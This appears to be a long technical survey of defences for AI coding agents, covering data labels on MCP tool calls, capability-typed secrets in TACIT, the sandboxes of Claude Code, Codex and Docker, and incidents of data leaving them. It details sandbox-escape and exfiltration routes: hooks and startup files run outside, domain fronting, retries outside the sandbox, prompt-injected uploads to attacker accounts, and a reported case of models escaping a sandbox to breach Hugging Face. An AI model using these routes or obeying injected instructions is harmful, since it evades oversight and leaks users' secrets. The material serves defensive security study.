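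In August 2025, GitHub (2025) also announced that the hosted version of its server would scan calls to public repositories for credentials and block those that contained any, although users can usually override the block. The scan would not have protected the test user's salary or travel plans, which are not credentials. That December, GitHub (2025) introduced a Lockdown mode that restricts content from untrusted contributors in public repositories. This gives attackers less opportunity to inject instructions, but it is a poor fit for an agent whose job is to read strangers' bug reports.

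The same kind of leak appeared again in 2026 in GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents in response to events in a repository. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that researchers at Noma Security could extract private data by posting a single issue in a public repository. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes the leak to a misconfigured workflow.

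Agentic Workflows labels GitHub content, but it uses the labels to control what the agent reads. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, describes a trust scale running from merged code down to content from blocked users. According to GitHub's documentation, the software removes anything below a chosen level before it reaches the model. For public repositories, GitHub automatically sets the minimum to "approved", which admits content from owners, members and collaborators and excludes content from most strangers.

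A maintainer who wants an agent to sort strangers' bug reports has to lower that minimum or approve each report. If a report with planted instructions gets through, the labels do not prevent a leak. GitHub Next acknowledges that the system tracks private data but does not yet block its release. The remaining protection comes from a firewall, a sandbox and limits on what the agent can publish.

### Who assigns the labels

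A server is often best placed to label its own data. GitHub's MCP server, for example, can determine whether a repository is public, and it adds labels to its results if the client's configuration requests them. According to Microsoft, the scheme treats files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted.

The server's labelling code is more cautious. According to pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), which documents a version from May 2026, the code always labels issues as untrusted, even in private repositories, because an attacker may control their text. It labels files in a private repository as trusted because only collaborators can change them. If a search across several repositories matches any private one, the whole result is labelled private. The label does not list the readers, so the client has to get the list from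 GitHub when data is about to leave.

Agentic Workflows, by contrast, treats everything in a private repository as approved. If an employee copies a customer's complaint into a private issue, it would also treat any instructions planted in the complaint as approved.

Many MCP servers supply no labels, but a gateway, a program that handles the calls between an agent and its servers, can add them. Microsoft's open-source gateway propagates labels, publishes policies and evaluates them when a client requests it. So far it covers selected tools from Work IQ, the Microsoft servers that give agents access to email and Teams.

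A gateway protects only the calls that pass through it. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains how Agentic Workflows makes the gateway hard to bypass. The agent runs in its own container, an isolated environment with firewalled internet access, and can reach MCP tools only through the gateway. The gateway runs in a separate trusted container and starts the MCP servers itself. One component contains the GitHub-specific logic and assigns the labels, while another compares labels using rules that don't depend on what they mean. GitHub can therefore add a source such as Jira, a task tracker, by writing a new labelling component, without changing the comparison code.

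*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, a master's thesis (Ntousakis, 2026), proposes SAMOS, a gateway that labels tools instead of data. A developer or administrator marks both what each tool reads and where it writes as high or low confidentiality. In the GitHub case, SAMOS would block the agent when it tried to open the private repository, because the session had already handled a public issue. This stops the leak one step earlier than Microsoft's rule, but it would also stop a developer's agent from consulting private code to fix a publicly reported bug.

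Labels on tools are easier to write than labels on data, but a single label doesn't fit a GitHub tool that can read both public and private files. Ntousakis suggests either splitting the tool in two or having it report the confidentiality of each file. The second option requires labels on data again.

A third source of labels is the hints that MCP tools can already carry. A server can mark a tool as read-only or destructive, and as "open-world" if it deals with outside parties. Microsoft suggests always allowing read-only tools that are not open-world, and allowing read-only open-world tools only when all their arguments are public. Destructive tools might always require review. A client could also treat results from open-world tools as untrusted and results from tools that require a login as private. Using these hints saves developers from writing policies, but security then depends on the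 hints being accurate.

### Wrong and missing labels

A server's hints can be false. Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that a tool marked read-only could still delete a user's files, and tells clients not to rely on hints from servers they do not trust. Under Microsoft's suggested rules, a malicious server that marked its tool as read-only and not open-world could receive any private data the agent passed to it. Hints are therefore a reasonable basis for labels when a company runs its own servers, but not when a user installs an unknown server.

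Many servers provide no hints. The protocol's worst-case defaults then classify their tools as destructive and open-world, but Model Context Protocol reports that clients vary in how strictly they follow these defaults. A client that followed them and asked the user to review every call to a destructive tool would interrupt the user at each call to a server without hints.

Missing labels cause a less visible problem in Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's documentation lists the default label for unlabelled tool output as untrusted and public, and describes this as failing closed. In the May 2026 launch post, Microsoft gave the default as trusted and public, and asked developers whether they wanted something stricter.

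According to its documentation, the framework treats unlabelled data as untrusted but public by default. If a developer forgets to label a tool that returns customer records, a rule that allows only public data to leave does not stop those records. An integrity rule may still block the call, but only if it applies to the tool that sends the data. Developers can run the framework without enforcement and check its log for calls it would have refused. This helps them find labels that are too strict, but not secrets that nobody labelled.

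Labels in `_meta` also need support from both the server and the client, because an ordinary client does not act on a key it does not recognise. GitHub and OpenAI have proposed standard annotations for trust and sensitivity, but the proposal was still a draft in March 2026. Microsoft says it will work with the MCP community on a proposal for labels and policies. A standard would let more programs exchange labels, though a client would still have to decide whose labels to trust.

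### What the software enforces

The products implement less than the Teams example suggests. GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, updates a context label after each tool result and attaches it to the next call as a whole rather than labeling each argument. Agent Framework can label individual items in a tool's result, but it also checks outgoing calls against the context label. By default, it replaces untrusted results with references, and a quarantined model reads the contents when the agent needs them.

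| Software | Where it puts labels | What it enforces | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP server | Whole tool results | Nothing; the client must check | Optional feature |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | The agent's context and each call as a whole | Policies for selected GitHub tools | Experimental |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Items in tool results, and the context | Limits that developers set on each tool | Experimental, Python only |
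| Microsoft's MCP gateway | Single fields as well as whole messages | Policies that a client asks it to evaluate | Open-source prototype |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Individual GitHub items | A minimum level of trust for what the agent reads | Tracks private data but does not block its release |

The Teams policy therefore shows what the message format can express, but it is not yet evidence that field-level labels work in everyday use. The coarser checks can still stop the GitHub leak, because that attack makes the whole context both untrusted and private. However, they ask for approval more often than necessary.

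### Classified types

Another approach keeps secrets out of the model's context. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes short programs in Scala 3, and a compiler checks them before they run. The system, TACIT, is an MCP server, so existing agents such as Claude Code can use it without modification.

TACIT is built on capabilities, which are values that permit a program to do something, such as write to a file or open a network connection. In Scala 3, a function's type can record which capabilities the function uses. A function that uses none is pure, so it can compute a result but cannot write, send or print anything.

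When a program reads a file from a folder marked secret, TACIT returns the contents in a wrapper called `Classified`. The program can process the contents only by giving the wrapper a pure function, and the result comes back wrapped too. If the function tries to write the secret to an ordinary file, the compiler rejects the program.

Printing does not release the secret to the model either. If the agent prints a wrapped password, the ordinary output, which goes back into the cloud model's context, shows only `Classified(****)`. The user sees the password in the terminal through a separate channel that the agent cannot read. If a task requires understanding the secret text, the program can send it to a trusted local model, which returns a wrapped answer. An agent can summarize a confidential report this way and save the result in a secret folder without the cloud model reading the report or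 the summary.

Odersky and colleagues argue that systems which track labels at run time lose them once a value enters the model's conversation as ordinary text. Microsoft addresses this by labeling the whole context, which causes label creep. TACIT avoids label creep for secrets because the context never contains them, but the agent cannot choose its next step based on the contents of a secret file. The wrapper also has no reader list, so there is no direct way to specify that a message may go to Ben but not to Chloe.

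Odersky and colleagues tested the system on a software project that contained API keys, a database and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections and added 11 requests in which the user directly tried to obtain secrets, for 131 trials per model. With the wrapper, no secret appeared in the agent's output with either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or MiniMax M2.5. Without it, Sonnet leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax in 11.

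Most of the difference came from the direct requests. Sonnet resisted all 120 injections even without the wrapper, so those trials provide little evidence of how much the wrapper helps a model that is already hard to manipulate. MiniMax revealed secrets in response to eight of the 11 direct requests. The compiler gives both models the same protection, which is useful when users can't be sure how a particular model will behave.

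The extra checking did not make the agents much less capable. On simulated customer-service tasks, three models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. Odersky and colleagues attribute the gains to the clearer structure of the data and the compiler's error messages. On a set of real software bugs, MiniMax solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it, perhaps because fixing bugs relies more on shell commands.

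TACIT's protection is weakest for shell commands. The compiler checks the agent's Scala code but not the programs that the code launches, so only an allowlist restrains outside commands. Odersky and colleagues therefore recommend adding a sandbox. A sandbox cannot replace TACIT, though, because if an agent is allowed to open a private file and contact a cloud model, the sandbox would let it send the file to that model. TACIT does not cover leaks through timing, and it depends on someone designating the right folders. A password saved outside those folders reaches the model as ordinary text.

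## What deployed sandboxes restrict and what they leave open

TACIT needs a sandbox to restrain the programs that an agent launches from the shell, and several coding agents now include one.

The main public evidence of what these sandboxes enforce is the vendors' own documentation. Willison (2026), in *How we contain Claude across products*, a note on an Anthropic article of the same name, complains that such documentation is rarely thorough, which makes it hard to know how far to trust the products. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code is unusually detailed. Anthropic's admissions of gaps are stronger evidence than its descriptions of protections, since a company has little reason to invent weaknesses in its own product.

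### The boundary around Claude Code's commands

On macOS, Anthropic uses Seatbelt, a sandboxing framework built into the operating system. On Linux, it uses bubblewrap, an open-source tool that limits what a program can see on the computer and does not need administrator rights. The sandbox does not work directly on Windows, so Windows users have to run Claude Code inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux within Windows, to use it.

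The operating system applies the sandbox's limits to each shell command and every process it starts, so a downloader launched by a build script has the same limits as the script. By contrast, Claude Code checks its permission rules against the text of a command before running it. A command can do more than its name suggests, and only the sandbox's limits apply to what the process actually does.

As of October 2026, Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user enables it. If the sandbox cannot start because a required package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. Users can change a setting to make it exit instead, and companies can impose that setting on all their developers.

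Once Claude Code's sandbox is on, commands can write only to the current working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added. But they can read almost the whole computer, including files where other programs store passwords and keys. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block, so users must either name each one or turn on a setting that blocks reads from the home directory and other places that hold personal files.

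Some files stay read-only even inside the working directory. These include Claude Code's settings, its list of MCP servers and its hooks, which are scripts that it runs automatically at fixed points. Shell startup files, editor settings and Git hooks are also protected. A command that could edit these files might give itself new permissions or add a program that later runs outside the sandbox. Users cannot exempt individual paths and can remove the protection only by turning off all the file limits.

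### The network proxy

A sandboxed command has no direct connection to the network. On Linux it runs in a separate network environment with no outside link, and on macOS Seatbelt blocks every connection except the one to Claude Code's proxy. The proxy checks each requested hostname against lists of allowed and denied domains. Programs that cannot use a proxy, such as most database drivers, fail to connect even when the host they need is on the allowed list.

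The allowed list starts empty, and what happens when a command needs a new host depends on how the user runs Claude Code:

- With manual approval, Claude Code asks the user, who can allow the host for the session or permanently.
- In auto mode, the agent names the hosts that a command needs, and a second model reviews them together with the command. Its approval covers only that command.
- In the mode that skips permission checks, the proxy allows hosts that are not on the list, unless the user has turned on a strict setting. It still blocks hosts on the denied list.

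The last of these defaults is easy to overlook. If a developer turns off approval requests and relies on the sandbox instead, the allowlist may no longer restrict anything.

If a permitted name resolves only to a local address, such as one belonging to the user's own machine, the proxy refuses the connection unless the user has also permitted that address. Before version 2.1.284, the proxy connected to whatever address the name resolved to.

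The proxy does not decrypt TLS traffic by default, so it cannot check most web requests for secrets. It also relies on the host name the program supplies. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox might reach hosts that are not on the allowlist through domain fronting, in which the visible host name differs from the destination inside the encrypted request. Allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data leak even without domain fronting.

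An experimental setting lets the proxy decrypt traffic to protect credentials, but it does not filter content. A company that wants to inspect outgoing data has to supply its own proxy. Claude Code's domain lists don't apply to traffic that goes through that proxy, so the company has to do all the filtering itself.

### Why file and network limits need each other

A sandbox that leaves the network open does little to prevent exfiltration, as Anthropic's example of a stolen private key shows. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read nearly every file by default, so it relies mainly on network restrictions to keep secrets from leaking.

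If the sandbox restricts network access but not file writes, the agent can change a file that another program will run later, such as a shell startup script. That program runs outside the sandbox with full network access. Protecting such files from changes therefore helps enforce the network limit as well as the file limit.

This second failure takes more than one step, and none of them violates the sandbox's rules. The write is allowed because the sandbox doesn't restrict files, and the later program was never subject to the network limit. Denning's result that a sequence of secure operations is itself secure depends on labels staying attached to the data between operations. A sandbox attaches no label to the file, so the next program to open it has no indication that a confined program wrote it.

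Claude Code lets users turn off the file limits and keep the network limits. Anthropic recommends this only for work that the user trusts not to expand its own access. Claude Code ignores the setting if it appears in a project's files, so a downloaded project cannot weaken the sandbox this way. Smaller exceptions can also weaken the sandbox, such as permission to write to a directory of programs, which may let a command replace a program that later runs without limits.

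Anthropic notes that prompts and any files Claude reads go to the company, or to the user's chosen model provider, with or without a sandbox.

### What runs outside Claude Code's sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The built-in tools for reading files, editing files and fetching web pages follow permission rules instead. A sandbox rule that stops commands from reading a file does not stop the built-in reading tool, and the sandbox's list of allowed domains does not limit the web-fetching tool. Hooks and local MCP servers run with the user's full access.

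Sandboxing can leave a serious gap when a secret passes through several tools. A sandboxed command can read a private file and print part of it, which puts the text into the model's context. If the model later includes that text in a web request or a call to an MCP server, the text bypasses the sandbox's proxy. A permission rule might stop the call, but the sandbox has no record of where the text came from.

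Shell commands can also run outside the sandbox. When a command fails inside it, Claude may retry it outside. With manual approval, the user decides whether to allow the retry, and in auto mode a second model decides. In the mode that skips permission checks, the command runs without a prompt. A user's rule approving a command also approves running it outside the sandbox, which many users may not expect.

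Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a careless click can let a command run without the sandbox's limits, because a process outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce them for each command. Users can disable retries outside the sandbox.

Some programs do not work in the sandbox, so users can list commands that should always run outside it. Anthropic suggests this for Docker, which runs software in isolated containers. But if a listed command takes its instructions from a file in the working directory, Claude can write that file and then run the command with full access.

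Anthropic's open-source sandbox runtime applies Seatbelt or bubblewrap to the entire Claude Code process, so the restrictions also cover the file tools, hooks and local MCP servers, which the command-only sandbox leaves out. Anthropic considers the command-only sandbox insufficient for agents that run fully unattended.

On Linux, the runtime compiles its list of protected paths once, at launch, so it does not protect the hooks of a repository that the agent creates during the session. On macOS, it checks each write as it happens and protects hooks in new repositories too.

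### Credential masking

An agent often needs a credential to do its work, such as a token for uploading code to GitHub. If the sandbox simply hides the token, the upload fails. Masking lets a command use the token without seeing it. Anthropic's version works as follows:

1. The user names the credential and the hosts that may receive it.
2. Claude Code creates a placeholder for the session and gives sandboxed commands the placeholder in place of the token.
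3. A command builds its request as usual, with the placeholder where the token should be.
4. The proxy checks the host against the allowed list and decrypts the request.
5. If the host is one that the user chose for this credential, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token and sends the request on.

If the user has allowed the token only for GitHub's API, a malicious script that tries to send the token to another permitted host sends a meaningless placeholder instead. The command's output and logs also contain only the placeholder, so the token does not enter the model's context through them.

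If the user doesn't name any hosts, the proxy inserts the real token in requests to every host on the allowed list. Masking requires the experimental decryption setting. Without it, the placeholder reaches the server unchanged and the login fails, but the real token doesn't leak.

Requests to Amazon's cloud service must carry a signature that the client computes from a secret key. Replacing the placeholder would leave that signature wrong, so the proxy has to sign the request again with the real key. It cannot do this for certain kinds of upload.

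On Linux, Claude Code can mask a credential file, which gives commands a copy containing a placeholder. On macOS, it blocks the file instead. A user can also mask only part of a file by supplying a pattern that matches the secret. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code by default issues a warning and, on Linux, leaves the real file readable, so a small change in the file's format could expose the credential.

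Masking hides a credential's value, but a command that cannot see the GitHub token can still do anything on GitHub that the token permits. Masking also cannot protect secrets the agent has to read, such as a design document or a salary, because the agent cannot work with a placeholder in place of the information it needs.

### Codex

OpenAI's Codex also uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. On Linux it adds seccomp, which filters a program's requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Codex also has a native Windows sandbox.

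The most important difference is that OpenAI applies the sandbox automatically in the default permissions mode. According to OpenAI's September 2026 documentation, that mode lets the agent edit files and run routine commands in its workspace but requires approval to use the internet or go beyond the workspace.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that commands have no network access until the user turns it on. The proxy that filters hosts is a separate feature, also off by default, so a user who enables network access but not the proxy gives commands unrestricted network access. In Claude Code, turning on the sandbox also turns on its proxy.

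Codex makes the whole Git directory read-only, along with directories that hold agent configuration. Claude Code protects only the parts of the Git directory that can run code or change settings, so the commands it runs can still make commits.

By default, Codex's proxy blocks any hostname that resolves to a private address, whereas Claude Code's proxy lets an allowed hostname resolve to another machine on a company's internal network. OpenAI describes the Codex check as best-effort because an attacker who controls a domain might change its address between the check and the connection. OpenAI advises users who face that threat to add controls at a lower level of the network.

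A newer Codex system, still in beta in July 2026, gives users finer control over files. OpenAI's *Permissions* shows how to deny reads across the whole disk except for the workspace and the system files that common tools need. Users can also hide files inside the workspace, such as those containing project passwords. If the operating system cannot enforce the chosen policy, Codex refuses to run the command, which is a safer default than Claude Code's of continuing without a sandbox.

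These profiles govern only local commands. App connectors, MCP servers and browser tools have separate controls, as do commands the user has approved to run outside the sandbox. OpenAI also warns that a file written inside the sandbox may later run outside it.

The cloud version of Codex makes secrets available during environment setup and removes them before the agent starts work. This protects secrets more completely than masking does, but the agent can't use them.

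OpenAI (2026) reports that its own staff use Codex with stricter settings than the product's defaults. The company requires the sandbox, permits network access to expected hosts, blocks a public text-sharing site and asks for approval before connecting to unfamiliar domains. Although OpenAI controls both the agent and its settings, it still lets some common commands, such as those that view proposed code changes, run outside the sandbox without approval.

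### Virtual machines

Docker Sandboxes run the whole agent inside a small virtual machine. Docker's *Isolation layers* explains that each of these machines has its own kernel, whereas containers share the host computer's kernel. The agent has administrator rights inside the machine and can install whatever it needs. The boundary is the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine. The agent can reach the host's files only if the user shares them. The agent's built-in file tools also run inside the boundary, which closes one of the gaps in Claude Code's own sandbox.

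The files the user shares then become the main weakness. The standard command for starting a sandbox shares the current directory and lets the agent change everything in it, including Git hooks, build files and editor settings. Some of these run on the host when the user next commits, builds or opens the project. Docker warns that changes to Git hooks do not appear in Git's usual list of changes, and tells users to review the agent's work as they would a contribution from someone they don't trust. Unlike Docker's default setup, Claude Code and Codex make Git hooks read-only to sandboxed commands, but neither protects build files by default.

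The access rules also depend on a file's path. If the shared directory contains a hard link, which is a second name for an existing file, the agent can read and change that file even if its other name is outside the directory.

Docker offers a "clone mode" in which the agent works on a private copy and cannot change the original. This protects the project from tampering but does little against exfiltration, because the agent can still read everything in the original directory, including password files that Git ignores. Users can also start a sandbox with no shared project.

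All outgoing TCP connections, which include ordinary web traffic, pass through a proxy on the host. Docker blocks destinations not on an allowed list, but the default list contains broad entries, such as one that covers many Google services besides Google's AI models. In March 2026, Docker described domain fronting as inherent to HTTPS proxying, so the problem Anthropic warns about is not limited to Claude Code.

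Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a form of masking similar to Anthropic's. The host's proxy replaces the authentication header in requests to listed domains, and the agent gets only a placeholder. But an add-on package can request the real token, and signing in from inside the sandbox can leave a real token there. By default, Docker also forwards the user's SSH agent, a program that keeps private keys and uses them on request. Programs in the virtual machine cannot copy the keys, but any of them can use the SSH agent to log in to a server or sign data.

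Anthropic uses a virtual machine for Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, because many of its users cannot judge whether a shell command is safe. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so no outside process had the authority to grant exceptions. But the product stopped working if the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent loop outside and kept code execution inside. It judges the effect on security to be minimal. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers outside, partly because some need to reach databases on the user's computer.

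Cowork runs in an isolated virtual machine, so the security software that companies use to detect attacks cannot monitor what happens inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

| | Claude Code's sandbox | Codex | Docker Sandboxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | No | Yes, in the default permissions mode | Yes, for any agent the user starts with it |
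| What is inside | Shell commands and the programs they start | Shell commands and the programs they start | The whole agent |
| Default write access | Working directory and a temporary directory, except protected paths | Workspace and temporary directories, except protected paths | The virtual machine and the shared directory |
| Default network access | New hosts need approval, except in the mode that skips checks | None | Hosts on a list with some broad entries |
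| Local MCP servers | Outside, with the user's full access | Under separate controls | Outside, on the host |

Every product here leaves local MCP servers outside its main boundary. A stronger sandbox would not change that, because the servers are useful when they reach things that code inside the sandbox cannot. Checks on labels in MCP messages apply to calls to these servers, so sandboxing and label checks cover different parts of the agent.

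### Anthropic's approval figures

Anthropic argues for the sandbox on the grounds that users approved roughly 93% of requests and that the sandbox cut the number of requests by 84%. It also says that users paid less attention to each request as the number grew.

A 93% approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, because a careful user would approve that many requests if 93% were harmless. The later study in which most testers approved a plainly dangerous command is much better evidence of inattention. Anthropic also found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but interrupt the agent more often. They may be supervising the work as a whole instead of judging each step, which requires them to notice when something goes wrong.

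If a developer would normally see 100 requests and refuse seven, an 84% cut leaves 16 requests. The published figures do not include how many of those seven are among the 16. Many probably are, because the sandbox removes requests for commands that stay within its limits. But a command within those limits can still delete work in the current directory or send data to a permitted host.

The two percentages also describe different groups, the first the product's users and the second Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic has not published the number of sessions or the kinds of request behind either figure. The 84% also doesn't account for the work of setting up a sandbox, which Anthropic has called high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring. Company figures like these are good evidence of how a product changes its users' routine, but measuring its effect on leaks would require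 counting leaks or attempted leaks with and without the sandbox.

### Fifteen routes to a protected file

*The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) examines how the gaps between these controls combine in one working setup. Shobhan Roy, a researcher at the University of Iowa, uses Claude Code on a program that simulates fluid flow. Some of the program's files contain scientific models that are unpublished or under a restrictive licence. The compiler has to read those files to build the program, but the agent must not, because it sends anything it reads to the AI model's provider.

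Roy's setup has four controls: a container, Claude Code's permission rules, its sandbox, and a file of instructions to the agent. He listed fifteen ways the contents of a protected file could reach the agent and judged whether each control would block them. The container blocks none of them because the protected files are part of the project it shares with the agent. The instructions state the rule but do not enforce it. The permission rules and the sandbox cover different routes from each other.

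| Which control refuses the route | Number of routes | Kinds of route |
|---|---|---|
| Both permission rules and sandbox | 2 | Reading the file directly or converting it to another text format |
| Sandbox only | 7 | Indirect reads in which the command's text does not match a forbidden program and file |
| Permission rules only | 1 | The agent's built-in tool for reading files |
| Neither | 5 | A build recipe, an MCP server, a hook, a compiler mode that prints the file, and the project's version history |

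These counts describe one configuration, in which a third of the routes are open. The share of attacks that would succeed could differ, because each route stands for a whole class and some classes are much easier to use than others. The study makes 60 judgements, one for each combination of route and control, and most rest on reasoning rather than observation. Nine come directly from the rules or from Anthropic's documentation, 21 are Roy's inferences, and 30 follow automatically because the container and the instructions block none of the routes.

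Roy saw only two of the routes refused, both in a test with decoy files. He did not try the other thirteen because a success would have disclosed the protected material, and a failure would have shown only that one command did not work. Nobody else checked his classification.

His permission rules show how hard it is to forbid reading by listing commands. Over five weeks, the list grew from 14 rules to 586, and from 10 distinct command names to 145. The last revision added no new names but fixed an inconsistency in which 15 commands could not read a protected directory but could still read a single protected file elsewhere.

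The rules also blocked useful work. In seven weeks Roy recorded 64 refusals, and 54 of them involved several commands on one line. Because Claude Code refused the whole line, it also blocked commands that no rule forbade. Roy classified only four of the 64 refusals as involving protected files, though the sorting method may have undercounted them.

The compiler is the hardest case. The sandbox's rules can specify a file but not which program may read it, so they cannot let the compiler read a file while blocking the agent that started it. Linux's type enforcement can make that distinction, but only an administrator can install the necessary policy. Roy found a similar obstacle in a recent system that tracks an agent's processes inside the operating system, because the compiler inherits the restrictions of the agent that launched it.

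Other products have comparable limits. Roy quotes GitHub as saying that Copilot's file-exclusion feature does not work in the command-line agent. Roy also quotes a similar statement from Cursor, a code editor, about its terminal and MCP tools.

Controlling who opens the file would not be enough in any case. A compiler's error message may quote the line that caused the error, and the finished program contains numbers from the protected models. Roy concludes that it remains to be decided which information the compiler may release, and that this cannot be done with rules about opening files. In information-flow terms, the compiler's output needs a declassification policy.

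Roy considers having a trusted intermediary build the program under a separate user account and send the agent a filtered reply. The agent cannot correct its mistakes if it learns only whether the build succeeded, but the full error message may reveal a protected line. Roy has chosen to let the agent see error messages and has not closed the compiler route, so he warns anyone with a similar arrangement to assume that protected content can still leave through the build's output.

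## Incidents in which data or commands crossed the sandbox boundary

Roy did not test thirteen of his fifteen routes, but other researchers have tested comparable ones on widely used products, and in most cases the vendor has accepted the finding. Almost all the public cases are demonstrations rather than thefts. The sandbox usually enforced its rules correctly, but data left through a destination the rules permitted, or a program outside the sandbox acted on a file the agent was allowed to write.

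### Permitted destinations

Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that blocks most internet access but must allow connections to Anthropic's servers. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published by the security firm PromptArmor two days after Cowork's launch in January 2026, demonstrates how that exception let files out. The researchers gave Cowork a folder of confidential property documents and another file that contained hidden instructions. When they asked for an analysis, the agent followed the instructions and uploaded a loan estimate containing financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers. It used Anthropic's Files API, which stores files in a customer's account, with the attacker's access key, so the file went to the attacker's account. Cowork did not ask for approval at any point.

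That demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.5, which resists injections better, sent out customer records the same way.

PromptArmor credits the researcher Johann Rehberger with finding the flaw earlier, in Claude's chat product. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) dates the discovery to October 2025. Anthropic had acknowledged the flaw but not fixed it when Cowork launched. Anthropic warned users to keep sensitive files away from Cowork and watch for suspicious actions, but few office workers could have spotted this attack. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic responded to the demonstration by updating the virtual machine.

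Anthropic later wrote of the case, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The proxy let the request through because its destination was on the allowlist. Anthropic now suggests treating each allowlist entry as granting access to every function at that host, which in this case included uploading files to any Anthropic account.

Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that intercepts traffic to its API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so a request with an attacker's key fails. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. Anthropic could not do this check on its servers, because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other customer.

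The proxy's location inside the virtual machine is also a weakness. Anthropic says that if the agent gained full administrative rights there, only the controls outside the virtual machine's kernel would still work.

The old rule in effect treated Anthropic's API as a single reader, although any customer could receive files there. The new rule is much more precise because it treats the user's own session as the destination, but the proxy still has no information about whether the data is secret. Anthropic could make this change fairly easily because it runs both the product and the service. A company that lets its agents use GitHub or a cloud storage service would need a similar account check for each service.

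**Vercel Sandbox.** Vercel, a web hosting company, sells a sandbox that runs customers' code, including code written by agents, in small virtual machines. A firewall outside each machine limits its network traffic. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* warns that untrusted code needs only one network path the designers failed to consider. Its product documentation, *Sandbox firewall*, calls the firewall a critical tool for preventing exfiltration.

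In October 2026, the security startup AIR reported a flaw that could let data leave a sandbox. Smalley (2026) explains in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that the flaw involves the digital certificates computers use to identify themselves. A specially made certificate could cause an approved server to send an attacker's server a request containing information from the sandbox. The sandbox's firewall would not block this because the sandbox itself would contact only the approved server.

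AIR said Vercel had asked for time because it did not yet know how to fix the flaw. Vercel did not immediately reply to Smalley's questions. AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman called the leak very hard to patch, which is plausible because the forwarding happens on a server that the sandbox does not control. Lampson's rule that a confined program may call only trusted or confined programs applies here too, because an allowlist lets a program contact a server but does not stop that server from forwarding the data it receives.

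Vercel had also offered rewards for finding such flaws. Firerun's *Vercel Puts $1M on the Line to Prove Its Sandbox Holds* (2026) describes a public challenge that opened in August, with up to $50,000 for each flaw that let someone defeat the firewall or escape the virtual machine. AIR believes the certificate flaw was longstanding, so it probably existed during the challenge.

**Docker Sandboxes.** SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports a flaw in Docker's version of credential masking. When a developer approved a kit, an add-on package for an agent, Docker recorded the domains that could receive the developer's real key. It did not recheck them on later runs. An attacker who distributed a malicious update to the kit could therefore redirect requests to a different server, and Docker would send the real key there without asking the developer.

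The researcher Payton Kennedy found that the flaw affected keys for 13 services, including OpenAI, GitHub and Anthropic. Docker introduced the flaw in version 0.43.0 and fixed it in version 0.55.0, released on November 30, 2026. According to Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, a single approval of the kit was enough to expose the key. Masking kept the key from the agent, as intended, but the proxy meant to protect it sent it to the attacker.

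Anthropic also warns that the operator of a remote MCP server can change what the server does after a user has approved it. The approval is useful only while the server stays the same, so a product has to detect changes and ask the user again.

**OpenAI and Hugging Face.** In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This was a real breach, not a researcher's demonstration. According to Firerun's summary of Hugging Face's investigation, the models exploited eight or nine previously unknown flaws in a server that stores software packages, then got out through network access that the sandbox permitted. A permitted server can itself be a target, since a flaw in it may give the agent access to everything that server can reach.

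### Host programs that act on the agent's files

An agent can get around a sandbox without a network connection if it can leave instructions for a program outside. In July 2026, the security company Pillar published seven findings about four coding products: the editor Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel write in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (2026) that in almost every case, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load, scan or treat as safe.

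| Product | What the sandbox left open to the agent | What acted outside the sandbox | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Changing the project's own copy of Python | Cursor's Python extension | Fixed |
| Cursor | Writing Git data in a directory with an unusual name | Cursor's Git extension | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Writing a hook configuration | Cursor's system for running hooks | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
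| Antigravity | Writing a configuration for editor tasks | The editor's task runner | Google lowered the severity |
| Antigravity | Using macOS features that the sandbox did not forbid | The operating system | Google lowered the severity |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | Contacting Docker's background service | Docker | Fixed |
| Codex | Running a Git command that was on a list of safe commands | Git, with options that did more than read | Fixed in version 0.95.0, with a bounty |

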